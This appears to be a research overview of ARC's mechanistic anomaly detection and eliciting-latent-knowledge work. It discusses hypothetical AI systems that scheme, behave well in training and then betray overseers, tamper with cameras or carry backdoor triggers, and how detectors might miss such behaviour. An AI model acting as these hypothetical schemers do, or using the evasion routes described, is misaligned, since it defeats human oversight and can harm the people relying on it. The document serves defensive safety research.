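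A case from a podcast interview shows that the choice matters. Filan, the host, asked Mark Xu of ARC about an AI that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and whether its behaviour on day 50 would count as anomalous if training covered only 40 days. Xu answered that any argument for why the AI behaves well in training must include a lemma (an intermediate step) that the AI's check for day 50 always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the lemma fails and the detector flags the input. Unlike the rule in the formula, Xu's version has to recheck every such lemma on x*. If G were built on the assumption that the lemma holds, it would predict a low loss on day 50, and an AI that also faked its results would match that prediction. Xu acknowledged that his version could flag too much, since a system trained entirely before 2024 might set off the alarm just by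 reading the date.

### The property that G should have

Everything now depends on what counts as an estimate "given Π". Christiano and colleagues look for conditions that would settle this, starting from the principle that G should not be able to predict its own errors. In their example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit could equally well be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument showing that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Another showing that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and all twenty together give the true value, 78. Before G takes in the first argument, its best guess at its next estimate should be 90, because if it could foresee a rise it should have made the change already. In general, whenever Π′ is part of Π,

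G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

They call this iterated estimation, after the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. A related condition, error orthogonality, says that G's error on Y should also be uncorrelated with its estimate of any other quantity X. For any Π₁ and Π₂ that are parts of Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

If this were not zero, we could improve the estimate of Y by adding some multiple of the estimate of X, so G would not be using all the information available to it.

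For anomaly detection, these conditions would rule out a G if Π could be used to predict whether its estimate for x* was too high or too low, but they don't guarantee that Π contains the relevant reasons. They are also hard to use in a search for G. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and returning G(Y | Π′), without being any better at estimating. Since even the simplest equation contains G's own code, the conditions also don't help determine what G should return for simple inputs.

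Two older requirements do more to connect the average with single inputs. Linearity means that the estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates. Respect for proofs means that, given a proof that a quantity is not negative, G never gives it a negative estimate. If D is a finite list of inputs, then by linearity the estimate of the average loss is the average of the estimates for the separate inputs. A loss is never negative, so by respect for proofs none of these estimates is negative either. If they average 0.01, at most 2% of them can be 0.5 or more. An explanation of a low average therefore carries over to almost every input in D, and a detector that flagged estimates above 0.5 would raise few false alarms there. But this bound does not cover inputs from elsewhere, and it does not guarantee that the estimate is high when it should be. The two requirements are also too weak to single out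 a sensible G. Neyman found an algorithm that meets both for circuits of logic gates, but its estimates change when someone adds an argument that contains no useful information.

### Why accuracy was not the answer

One way to avoid having G estimate its own output is to look at its actual errors over some distribution of problems. Christiano and colleagues call an estimator f accurate with respect to X if

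E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where X is anything that might predict the errors. If X is the constant 1, this means only that f has the right mean. That is a weak condition, as one of their examples shows. Let Y be 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and let f be 3c₂, which leaves out c₁ altogether. This f has the right mean, and its errors are uncorrelated with its own values, yet it is typically off by about 2. Testing it with X equal to c₁ exposes the omission, but someone has to think of testing c₁.

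They considered requiring accuracy with respect to many such predictors at once, but gave up on it because of two case studies. The first involved estimating the average product of several correlated Gaussian variables. Even finding the best weighted sum of two partial calculations is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. They conjecture that no other efficient way of combining the two would be accurate either. An approximate method exists, but it can become extremely slow when the two calculations nearly coincide.

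The other case study was about the permanent of a square matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. If no entry is negative, the permanent can't be negative. But the way of combining three simple estimates that is accurate in the paper's sense gives a number slightly below zero for a three-by-three matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s. Multiplying two of the estimates and dividing by the third gives sensible answers for matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1, but isn't accurate in that sense.

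They think the greatest limitation may be that accuracy depends on an arbitrary choice of distribution. This is especially awkward for anomaly detection, where x* may not come from any specified distribution. They still believe that a good G would satisfy some version of the principle, but they don't have a version they are happy with.

### When the average is right and the cases are wrong

A language model might have a loss of 1 on half of D and 5 on the other half, for an average of 3. If π leads G to estimate 5 for the first half and 1 for the second, the average is exactly right, but every separate estimate is off by 4, and the detector would flag the inputs that the model handles best. The vault is less exposed to this problem because its average loss is so close to zero. A wrong π could misplace the 1% of failures, but if the average is still right and each estimate is either 0 or 1,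 the estimates would be wrong on at most 2% of D. Language models don't have this protection because their losses stay well above zero.

A false explanation can even make a model look better than it is. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes, retells an example from the developers of causal scrubbing, which ARC has named as another possible way to define an explanation. Causal scrubbing swaps inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is true, then measures how much of the model's performance remains. In the example, a model has to decide whether a logical formula has a solution. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one earns 1. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Abstaining scores 0. The model guesses in easy rounds and abstains in hard ones, so it scores 0 in hard rounds.

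Suppose we use the false explanation that the model answers hard rounds correctly. Under this explanation, a hard round is interchangeable with an easy round in which the model guessed right. Half of the swaps therefore put a correct guess into a hard round, which raises the average score on hard rounds from 0 to 5. An explanation that raises the score in one place can leave out something real in another and still match the overall average.

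In its 2022 post, ARC already asked how much of the gap between the result on x* and the average comes from the reasons that explain the variance on D. Getting the size of the variance right isn't enough to answer this, because the estimates also have to track the losses input by input. Let v be the average squared difference between the loss on an input and the estimate for that input. In the language model example, the losses and the estimates both have variance 4, but v is 16. If v is small, large errors on D must be rare, since at most a fraction v/t² of the inputs can have an estimate that is off by t or more.

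Whether v counts as small depends on the variance of the loss. In the vault example, a π that gave every input an estimate of 0.01 would have a v of only 0.0099, but that is the entire variance. This π explains none of the variation and would let the faked recording through. To do better, π has to separate the thefts from the other cases, which is how it comes to use a feature like d. If D contained no thefts, the loss would never vary and there would be no variation to explain. ARC avoids this problem in its example by asking for an explanation of the pictures themselves, which have millions of pixels and agree between cameras and from one moment to the next.

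Another possible requirement is that π should give the right average loss on random subsets of D. Errors still cancel within a subset, and if the overall average is right, the expected squared error of the average over k independently drawn inputs is about v/k. The variance of the true subset averages shrinks by the same factor, so one again has to compare v with the variance of the loss. In the language model example, the true average over 10,000 inputs typically differs from 3 by about 0.02, and the estimate differs from 3 by the same amount in the opposite direction. The resulting error of 0.04 looks small, but it is twice the typical variation in these averages. Subsets chosen for a reason, such as all the legal documents, are a better test for errors tied to a particular subject. But requiring the right average on such a subset is the same as requiring accuracy with an X that is 1 inside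 the subset and 0 outside it, and it brings back the problem of combining many such requirements.

Simple algebra proves that either requirement would repair the account of individual cases in D, but nobody has proved that a π which meets them gives the right verdict on an x* from outside D. A π that listed the loss on every input in D would meet both requirements without giving any reasons. The limit on the length of π rules out such a list only if D is much larger than the network. Several explanations that do give reasons may also fit D equally well but disagree about x*.

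### Inputs with no shared reason

Some good results have no general reason. A network that has memorised a telephone number does well on that number because it stored it, and that reason doesn't apply to any other input. If π has to explain the variation across inputs, it must list each memorised fact. The length limit may allow this, since the weights have to store those facts too, but then it is unclear what counts as a "normal reason".

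ARC's 2022 proposal for explanations with many parts shows the difficulty. Let ε be a small number greater than the probability that anything like camera tampering occurred in the training data. Any selection of the parts of π that still accounts for a share 1 − ε of the good results might be the full set of legitimate reasons, so the detector flags x* if even one such selection fails to account for the result on x*. The parts must resemble terms in a sum. If a selection could include or exclude any individual input, some selection would always leave out x*, and the detector would flag every input.

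Suppose ε is one in a billion and the good results have a billion reasons, all equally common. Dropping any single reason still leaves enough of the results explained, so the detector flags every input that depends on just one reason. It also flags inputs that depend on a memorised fact if that fact accounts for less than ε of the good results. ARC suggests making ε smaller, or having the AI choose plans whose reasons occur in roughly the usual proportions. A smaller ε requires cleaner training data, and even then a harmless memorised answer looks much like a harmful response to a rare trigger, because each is a special case that covers very few inputs.

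Xu was more hopeful about new inputs drawn from D itself. He told Filan that, given a million clean samples, the detector can flag every mechanism that did not appear among them, and the rate of false alarms should be about one in a million. That rate is reasonable for any one unseen mechanism, but the combined rate for all of them can be much higher. By the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next input involves a new mechanism is roughly the share of sampled inputs whose mechanism appeared only once. If 100,000 of the million inputs each relied on a memorised fact that no other input used, about one new input in ten would set off an alarm.

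Filan raised a similar worry about an AI journalist that has to report on a coup unlike anything in its first million samples. Xu replied that the AI could still be reasoning in the same way, just as a model that has learned to add can apply the same algorithm to larger numbers. That is a good answer when the model has learned something general, but it doesn't help with facts the model learned one at a time.

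### A hope without a conjecture

A theorem about step 2 would have to say that, if π meets certain conditions on D, the estimate for x* is high whenever the network did well on x* for a different reason. But "a different reason" has no definition apart from what some detector flags. Winer's complaint, in a June 2026 overview for ARC, that the hope is not yet a well-defined conjecture therefore makes sense. He added that nobody had provided serious evidence for it. He could not begin to spell out how such detection would work and had no sense that anyone else at ARC could, although many of his colleagues still thought it possible.

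Researchers can run experiments without the missing definition by using models whose mechanisms they know. ARC suggested cases such as a language model that says yes when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. The detector sees only examples where the model believes the first statement, and then has to notice when the model says yes because it believes the second. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors that use a model's internal features. Some worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. These detectors did not start from an explanation of the loss, so the results are better evidence about the simpler methods that Neyman hopes to improve on than about his own proposal.

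The right answer is well defined in a version of the problem that Christiano and colleagues call safe distillation. A fast model f and a slow model s perform the same task, and people trust only s. The developer finds a Π that explains why the two agree on D. G then uses Π and the record of f's computation on x* to estimate what s would output on x*. If the estimate differs from f's output, f may have departed from the behaviour that people trust. The developer can safely give G the full record of f's computation, because G has to estimate the output of a different model. The developer can also check G's estimates by running s on a few inputs. But this version applies only where a trusted model can already do the task, however slowly.

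## When several explanations account for the same loss

Neyman's procedure for judging an input starts by finding an explanation of why the model does well on D. There is usually more than one, and they can give different verdicts on the same input. Take the vault again, where the average loss is 0.01 because the cameras still show the diamond 99% of the time, and suppose that every robber in D brings a drill. At least three explanations give the right average:

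- **The diamond explanation.** The diamond stays in the vault 99% of the time, and the cameras show whatever is in the vault.
- **The camera explanation.** The system does whatever will make the cameras show a diamond, and it is good enough at this to succeed 99% of the time.
- **The drill explanation.** Robbers use drills, and the defences withstand drills well enough that the diamond stays 99% of the time, so the cameras show it.

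In one new input, the system lets a thief take the diamond and feeds the cameras an old recording. In another, which comes from Matolcsi, a robber builds a swarm of nanobots to snatch the diamond, but the system builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place before it has left the vault. The cameras show a diamond in both cases, so the loss is 0.

| | Theft with faked recording | Nanobot attack defeated |
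|---|---|---|
| Diamond explanation | Flag | No flag |
| Camera explanation | No flag | No flag |
| Drill explanation | Flag | Flag |
| Flag if any explanation fails | Flag | Flag |
| Flag only if all explanations fail | No flag | No flag |

The camera explanation doesn't flag the recording, because the system always gets a diamond onto the cameras. The drill explanation wrongly flags a good defence. There was no drill to withstand, so it gives no reason to expect the diamond to be there, and G returns to its high default estimate of the loss. Only the diamond explanation gets both cases right. People would choose it because they already know they care about the diamond, but the average loss gives no reason to prefer it.

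### Two ways to combine the verdicts

The last two rows of the table are rules for a detector that has several adequate explanations. The strict rule flags x* if at least one of them fails to account for the result, and the lenient rule flags x* only if they all fail. Neither rule gets both cases right. (A majority vote would, but only because of which three explanations are on the list. A separate explanation for each make of drill would change the outcome.)

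ARC chose the strict rule in the appendix to its 2022 post, where every selection from π that covers at least 1 − ε of the good results is a candidate for the full set of legitimate reasons. The true set must be among the candidates, since leaving out all the bad reasons reduces coverage by at most ε. If the cameras show a diamond on x* purely because of tampering, the true set fails to account for it, so the strict rule flags x*. If the reasons never operate together, the detector can remove the reason at work on x* and check whether the rest still cover at least 1 − ε of the good results, without searching through the candidates.

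The lenient rule gives no such guarantee. ARC points out that tampering may have some small probability on D even if it never happened in the training data, so the best π would include it alongside the ordinary reasons. The whole of π is itself a candidate, so a detector that flags a result only when every candidate fails to account for it would never flag anything π includes, even tampering. The lenient rule does prevent false alarms if the true set of legitimate reasons is a candidate, because that candidate accounts for every result with a legitimate reason.

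(In one reply under the post, Christiano describes the strict rule the wrong way round, with an alarm when the search finds no failing candidate. His other replies and the appendix show that this was a slip.)

The strict rule's guarantee also depends on what π contains, because the candidates are all parts of a single π. If the search for explanations had returned only the camera explanation, with no part about the diamond, the rule would not have flagged the recording. Christiano suggested that the rule might instead cover every possible explanation, if this did not add false alarms, but the drill explanation shows that it easily could.

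### Replacing a decision with a constant

In the comments on ARC's post, Vikrant Varma objected that a deceptive model's scheming is one of the causes of its good behaviour in training. The explanation π will therefore include the scheming, and will also account for the model's behaviour when it later lies.

Christiano's reply is the main argument for the strict rule. Suppose that the model considers before each answer whether to tell the truth or turn on its overseers. Let t(x) be 1 if it decides to tell the truth and 0 if it doesn't, let h(x) be the honest answer, and let s(x) be the answer that would best serve its plans. Its output is then

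t(x)·h(x) + (1 − t(x))·s(x).

On D, the model always decides to tell the truth, so its output is always h(x). A full π includes the reasoning behind t. But an explanation that replaces this reasoning with the constant 1 still accounts for everything the model does on D, so it is a candidate under the strict rule. Suppose that on x* the model expects a theft but reports that the diamond will be safe. With t fixed at 1, the candidate implies the honest answer, that the diamond will be gone. Because the candidate fails to account for the lie, the detector flags x*, even though the full π accounts for the lie.

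The substitution works without anyone knowing that t is about honesty, but for the same reason it also works for any other decision that came out the same way throughout D. If a vault system checks for nanobots and never finds any in training, one can replace the result of the check with a constant "no". The candidate with that constant fails the first time nanobots appear, just as the other candidate fails on the first lie.

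The argument also needs t to be constant, or very nearly so. If the model lied on more than a share ε of D, fixing t at 1 would leave too much unexplained, and the result would not be a candidate. Matolcsi thinks this is a real danger, because a deceptive model may already commit small, unnoticed acts of subversion in training, which would make its eventual betrayal less new than it looks. He thinks it is probably impossible to assemble training data that are diverse enough and contain no misbehaviour.

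### When the explanation is a goal

A further objection is that t may not exist as a separate step. Matolcsi suspects that a scheming model betrays its overseers for its usual reason, the same one that made it behave well in training, which is that the action is the most useful one at the moment for gaining power in the long run. If the "usual reason" is defined broadly enough to include this motive, the detector doesn't flag the betrayal. If it is defined much more narrowly, the detector flags many kinds of harmless novelties. A definition in between may work, but Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed there had to be one.

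ARC had considered a similar case, in which a model trained to predict videos wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. In training it predicts accurately because it concludes that its survival depends on it, and after release it gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. ARC grants that both kinds of behaviour involve the same parts of the model, but hopes to distinguish them by what makes the outputs vary. In training, the outputs vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to report those beliefs stays the same. An explanation of that variation has to include the beliefs but can treat the decision as fixed. During the rebellion, the outputs vary with the model's strategy.

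That is plausible for a model that first works out the honest answer and then decides what to do with it. A model might instead go straight from its situation to the most useful output, with no decision to hold fixed.

"It does whatever gains it power" is one of many explanations that cite only an agent's goal and its competence. Matolcsi calls these explanations teleological and thinks no one can do without them. If someone asks why there will be food in the shop tomorrow, a sensible answer is that the staff are fairly competent and it's their job to fill the shelves. Hardly anyone could say where the shop buys its food or how it gets there. A full account of how a vault stays secure would also have to rely on explanations of this kind.

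The camera explanation has the same form. It cannot distinguish honest from dishonest success, because the system is competent and achieves its goal in both cases. The two differ only in how the system reached the goal, which the explanation leaves out.

Christiano would not accept the camera explanation as it stands. He wrote that a heuristic argument has to cover which activations are correlated, how, and why this leads to the right predictions, and that just asserting that a predictor works isn't enough. By that standard, "good enough to succeed 99% of the time" itself needs explaining, and in D the explanation would have to run through the diamond. This is a good answer as long as everything relevant happens inside the network, but it is weaker if the system hires guards or builds a second AI, since their workings are not in its weights. π can include only what the system has learned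 about them, which may be little more than what they are supposed to do and how good they are at it.

### Concepts that only resemble human ones

Ramana Kumar, another reader of ARC's post, thought that even an explanation in terms of activations could go wrong. π might refer to something in the predictor that looks like object permanence, the idea that things stay where they are unless something moves them, but is a group of circuits that behaves that way on D and not elsewhere. Or the predictor's concept of a diamond might include things people would not call diamonds. π could then account for the picture on x* just as it did in training, even though the real diamond was gone. Varma added that a robber with superhuman abilities might exploit such a mismatch.

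Christiano was willing to assume that the model's concepts are as strange as possible. He replied that, under the strict rule, an explanation covering both the training data and x* does no harm as long as another covers the training data alone. He asked for a concrete case, beginning with what happens in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed. Such a case is hard to construct because the predictor has to produce the right pictures. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake, some part of the predictor presumably has to track the fake, and that part would have played little role in training. If the predictor is wrong about what the cameras will show, developers can train it on the new data. Christiano couldn't find a counterexample and tentatively believed that there wasn't one.

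Kumar then argued that the proposal is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies, and ARC seemed to be defining "knows" in a way that ruled this out. Christiano disagreed, saying that one could look for a model that intuitively seems to distinguish two mechanisms when no heuristic argument does, or for a training process that produces an elaborate tampering plan that no heuristic argument can distinguish from the normal reason. Researchers could also test a finished method on real cases. "Unfalsifiable" is too strong for the programme as a whole, but without a definition of an explanation, ARC can answer any proposed counterexample by saying that the right definition would handle it.

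The discussion produced one question that people can study without settling what a model knows. When two distinct mechanisms can produce the same result, can an efficient algorithm always tell which one did? For example, the equation xⁿ = x (mod n), meaning that xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, holds for every whole number x if n is prime. It also holds for every x if n is a Carmichael number, a rare kind of composite number such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A number can therefore pass this test for two different reasons, but a small change to the test quickly separates primes from Carmichael numbers. Christiano said that in every case he knew of with two clearly distinct mechanisms, an efficient algorithm could tell them apart. The algorithm exists even when it is hard to find, for instance because someone has scrambled a program that computes "A or B".

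A counterexample here would mean that a detector could have the right π and still be unable to find out in reasonable time which reason applied. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* connects this problem to planning. An AI that relies on a predictive model may choose actions whose predicted outcomes look good, and people need a way to tell which of those outcomes are actually good.

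Christiano also asked whether two cases that an argument treats separately can always either be told apart efficiently or be covered by a single better argument. If so, there would be a principled way to count mechanisms, for example to judge whether resisting a drill and resisting nanobots are separate reasons for the diamond to stay. He had no formal way to state the question.

### The price in false alarms

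ARC accepts that the strict rule will flag harmless novelties. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in D, that alone explains all the good results. The system's first clever defence against a robber may then look as abnormal as tampering, even if the system already understood how to stop one. ARC considers this much more severe than the occasional false alarm on ordinary inputs.

Matolcsi says his colleagues agreed that something like the nanobot case would probably cause a false alarm, but they disagreed about how strange a harmless case has to be to trigger one. Matolcsi expected an alarm whenever a robber brought a somewhat different drill, while others thought it would take something more outlandish. He wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had an algorithm whose behaviour they could argue about.

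Vaniver, a third reader, pointed out that people often want an AI to do something unusual. A new cancer drug can't cure patients "for the normal reason" if there has never been a cure. Christiano answered that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy, but the cause of the patient's health can be new.

This is also why the diamond explanation is better than the drill explanation. It requires the link from diamond to camera but leaves open why the diamond is there. A detector that only has information about which results were good cannot determine which link to require. ARC concedes that the problem doesn't look fixable with a single sensor. It proposes using several sensors, because a diamond that is really there is a common cause of all their readings.

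How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the case that set off the alarm, or having people examine the case more closely. It adds that even a system confined to normal mechanisms could be superhuman, since its plans could be beyond human understanding as long as the last link was normal. But ARC recognises that a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some situations, and that people may be unable to judge the flagged case. If Matolcsi is right about the drills, operators may also stop paying attention to the alarm.

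### Would the best explanation settle it?

The shortest explanation and the least surprising one can lead to opposite verdicts, as they do for the model that decides whether to tell the truth. Using only the best explanation would be simpler, but the verdict could then depend on which of these counts as best.

Fixing t at 1 shortens the explanation by removing all the reasoning behind the decision, but it leaves a coincidence, that the model always decided the same way. Surprise accounting adds unexplained coincidences to the total. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions in D the decision could equally well have gone either way. Left unexplained, those decisions add 1,000 bits. If stating that the model wants power and expects to be caught if it lies in training takes 100 bits and accounts for every decision, the total falls by 900 bits. So the least surprising explanation includes the scheming,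 and it also covers the later betrayal. A detector that used only this explanation would not flag the lie, whereas one that used the shorter explanation would. The strict rule catches the lie because it involves starting from the fuller explanation and then trying versions with parts left out.

Choosing the shortest explanation has its own problems. Of the three vault explanations, the one about the cameras is arguably the shortest, at least in English. Winer's overview for ARC contains a more extreme example, though he uses it to make a different point. AlphaZero is a neural network that learned board games without any training data. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce all its weights. It would be hard to find a shorter description of the network. But this one explains little more than that training made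 the network good at winning. To learn anything about a particular move, you would have to repeat the training and then run the network.

Winer tentatively suggests that π could be a series of programs, starting with the short one, each longer but faster than the one before. The longer programs might come closer to describing how the network plays. Winer calls many of his thoughts on structure half-baked. The length limit in the matching sampling principle wouldn't rule out any of the three vault explanations, since it allows π to be about as large as the weights.

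### Tests on "quirky" models

To test detectors, Johnston and colleagues built a normal and an abnormal mechanism into two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on several sets of questions to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained "Bob". The detectors received only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, and then had to pick out Bob's answers from those to the hardest quarter.

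This design tests for both kinds of mistake. A hard question from Alice is a harmless novelty, like the nanobots, and the detector should let it pass. Bob's rule of thumb is the abnormal mechanism, and the detector should flag it even when it gives the right answer. An earlier version of the data used only the two names, so a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names they had not seen. With the one detector used to compare the two versions, the new task was at least as hard as the old one on every set of questions except modular addition.

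They tried many detectors, most of which measured how far a model's activations on a new question were from those on the trusted questions. Others measured how much each part of the network affected the answer. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random Bob case as more anomalous than a random Alice case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
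|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

On arithmetic, at least one detector was nearly perfect for both models. The best scores are slightly inflated because they come from choosing the best detector after seeing the results. On the other tasks, results ranged from excellent to no better than guessing, and no detector worked across all models and tasks.

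Some of the failures are less informative than they look. Llama never properly learned to treat the two characters differently on the hemisphere and science questions, so there was little to detect. In the science set, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, a much bigger change than the researchers intended. The population set had a similar flaw. Sentiment is the most worrying case because Llama learned the two behaviours there, but the best detector still reached only 0.74.

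More encouragingly, the detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer as when they disagreed. On Mistral, one of the better detectors scored 0.86 when they agreed and 0.84 when they disagreed. So the detectors were not just reacting to wrong answers, although they may have been reacting to the type of character rather than the reasoning. Most of the activation-based detectors also drew almost the same distinctions, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs. They tended to succeed where a simple linear measure already separated Alice's activations from Bob's. None of them used an explanation of the loss, so this is only indirect evidence about ARC's proposal.

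A more recent method comes closer to ARC's idea because it works with the loss. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes. They calculate this loss by treating the model's own output as the right answer. If the model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, their losses should rise and fall together. An input is suspect if its loss doesn't rise and fall with the losses on trusted inputs.

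They tested this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. One model answered normally unless the user's biography suggested a software engineer, in which case it replied with a message of hatred. The new method scored 0.98 on this model, while the best of four detectors based on activations scored 0.76. The new method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on quirky arithmetic. However, the arithmetic test was easier because its questions were no harder than the trusted ones and each character had only one name. Johnston and colleagues' detectors could also already handle this type of task.

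Keenan and colleagues also had to choose how to combine comparisons with many trusted samples, which is loosely similar to choosing between the strict and the lenient rule. For image classifiers, they tried averaging an input's similarity to all the trusted images. They also tried a more forgiving method, which averaged within each class of images and took the highest result, so that resembling one class was enough. The more forgiving method scored higher on a standard set of everyday images (0.96 to 0.93) but lower on traffic signs (0.90 to 0.98), on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards stopping attacks and penalises lost accuracy.

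In another test, they added images with the attacker's trigger to one classifier's trusted set, up to 5% of the total. The AUROC of plain averaging fell from 0.98 to 0.93, while that of the forgiving method, which accepts any single match, fell further, from nearly 1.00 to 0.88. The test reproduces on a small scale the problem Matolcsi worries about, misbehaviour hidden in the training data.

The method takes about 12 seconds per sample on a small language model, compared with a tenth of a second for the detectors based on activations. It also needs samples on which people trust the model's mechanisms as well as its outputs. It is hard to see where those samples would come from for a model that may have been scheming throughout its training.

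## From anomaly verdicts to what the model knows

ARC became interested in anomaly detection because of an older problem, which *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described using the first version of the vault. In that version, the AI has two parts. A predictor takes the current camera picture and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. A search then goes through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest. People can judge the videos, but many of the action sequences are too complicated for them to follow. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and then put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera, so that the predicted video would look perfect.

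The predictor must take the screen into account to predict that video, or it would predict an empty vault. The tampering must therefore leave some trace in the predictor's computation, even though every output people can check suggests that the diamond is safe. That is the latent knowledge ARC wants to elicit. Extra cameras would make deception harder, but the search would then favour plans that fool all of them, and Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on having cameras that no plan could fool.

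### Why asking the model is not enough

The obvious approach is to add a part to the network, called a reporter, that answers questions. Developers would train it on cases where people are sure of the answers, for instance because a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything it does. They would then hope the reporter also answers honestly in harder cases.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has inferred into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers in every easy case, so they have the same loss. When a screen hides the theft, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If people make systematic mistakes in the training answers, the simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistakes.

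Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to favour the translator and found a counterexample to each. For example, a penalty on slow answers should count against the simulator, which needs the finished video to predict what a person would think. But a reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it computes that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. If a robber disables the camera first, that reporter answers "safe" before the theft happens.

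They had more hope for checks on how the answers fit together across many cases. Suppose that plans with some odd feature corrupt the camera 49% of the time and independently save the diamond 1% of the time, so the camera shows a diamond in about half of all cases. People see how often the diamond appears but don't know that the feature leads to tampering, so they consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations. A simulator would therefore report each in about 25% of cases and both together almost never, whereas two independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator's answers would not have this artificial negative correlation. A more sophisticated reporter could learn to fake the right correlations, but it would do so by searching for a story that fits the video, whereas the translator is consistent because it exposes structure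 that the predictor already has.

In 2021, ARC was most excited about the approach of comparing the reasons for consistency, though it had no good account of what a reason is. By late 2022, ARC was working on this approach almost exclusively.

### The reduction and what it assumes

ARC's 2022 plan replaces the reporter with an anomaly test, which doesn't require anyone to label cases that people can't understand. Developers explain why the predictor's output shows a diamond in cases they know are free of tampering. If its output shows a diamond for a different reason on a new input, they treat this as evidence that the predictor has detected tampering.

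The data have to be clean but not perfect, because ARC's strict rule for raising alarms only requires tampering to have a probability below ε on D. By contrast, any systematic error in the answers used to train a reporter rewards the human simulator.

The diamond also has to be part of the normal cause. If the vault never changes in D, a predictor could do well by copying the last picture, and the explanation of its success would not involve the diamond. Varied data should prevent this, because a predictor that only copies pictures will fail when a thief gets in. But more varied data are harder to keep clean.

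Finally, the anomaly test has to track the cause. ARC uses Fermat's primality test to illustrate how this could fail. Carmichael numbers pass the test although they are not prime. Suppose someone uses it to search for a prime that also has a property rare among primes and common among other numbers. The search may well return a Carmichael number, just as a search for good-looking videos may return a faked one. People knew Fermat's test long before the 1970s, when they found a fast test that catches Carmichael numbers. Gradient descent might similarly produce a predictor without producing a way to tell its two kinds of success apart.

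Christiano estimated a roughly 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If no efficient algorithm can make the distinction, training a reporter won't work either, because no network of practical size could make it, whatever loss it was trained on. ARC was reluctant to take comfort in the argument that such a predictor doesn't know about the tampering and so has no knowledge to elicit, because an AI that disempowers people without knowing it is still a catastrophe.

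### A warning is less than an answer

The original problem requires more than detecting anomalies. In the formal statement by Christiano and colleagues, developers can ask the trained model questions in ordinary language, and it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Training and running the model should take about the same resources as before. They don't define knowledge, but they list signs of it. One sign is that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact in question, which lowers the model's loss.

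The reduction gives one bit of information about one kind of picture. An alarm means that the cameras will show a diamond for an unusual reason. It doesn't reveal where the diamond is, or whether that reason is a harmless novelty such as the nanobot defence. For a yes-or-no question, a perfect alarm would give the answer, because it would show that the apparent answer is wrong. Every other question would need its own observable pattern and clean data. Similarly, the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested on arithmetic could detect that a model was using the faulty rule, but couldn't provide the right sum.

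Christiano and colleagues argue that a narrow kind of elicitation may be enough for safety. When a video shows healthy humans, people have a simple explanation: the humans are healthy and the camera works. They need to know whether that explanation is true, but not what happened if it is false. In one example, Bob says that Paris is the capital of France. People assume he remembers it, so a method should reveal if a tiny machine in his head produced the answer. If Bob picks 7 as a random number, people have no explanation for his choice, and the method may treat a machine's interference as chance.

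That leaves subtle manipulation undetected, as they acknowledge, and it doesn't remove the problem of novelty. ARC thinks it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to review more closely if the aim is to catch a scheming model. But eliciting latent knowledge has to work in unfamiliar situations, because its purpose is to help people choose among plans they can't follow.

### Safe distillation

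ARC often works on the easier case of safe distillation, in which a trusted slow model (T, in Matolcsi's notation) defines the right answer for a fast model (U). T might use long chains of reasoning that U doesn't use, and U may be scheming to give bad answers after release. The task is to detect when U does something different from what T would do, in about the time it takes to run U.

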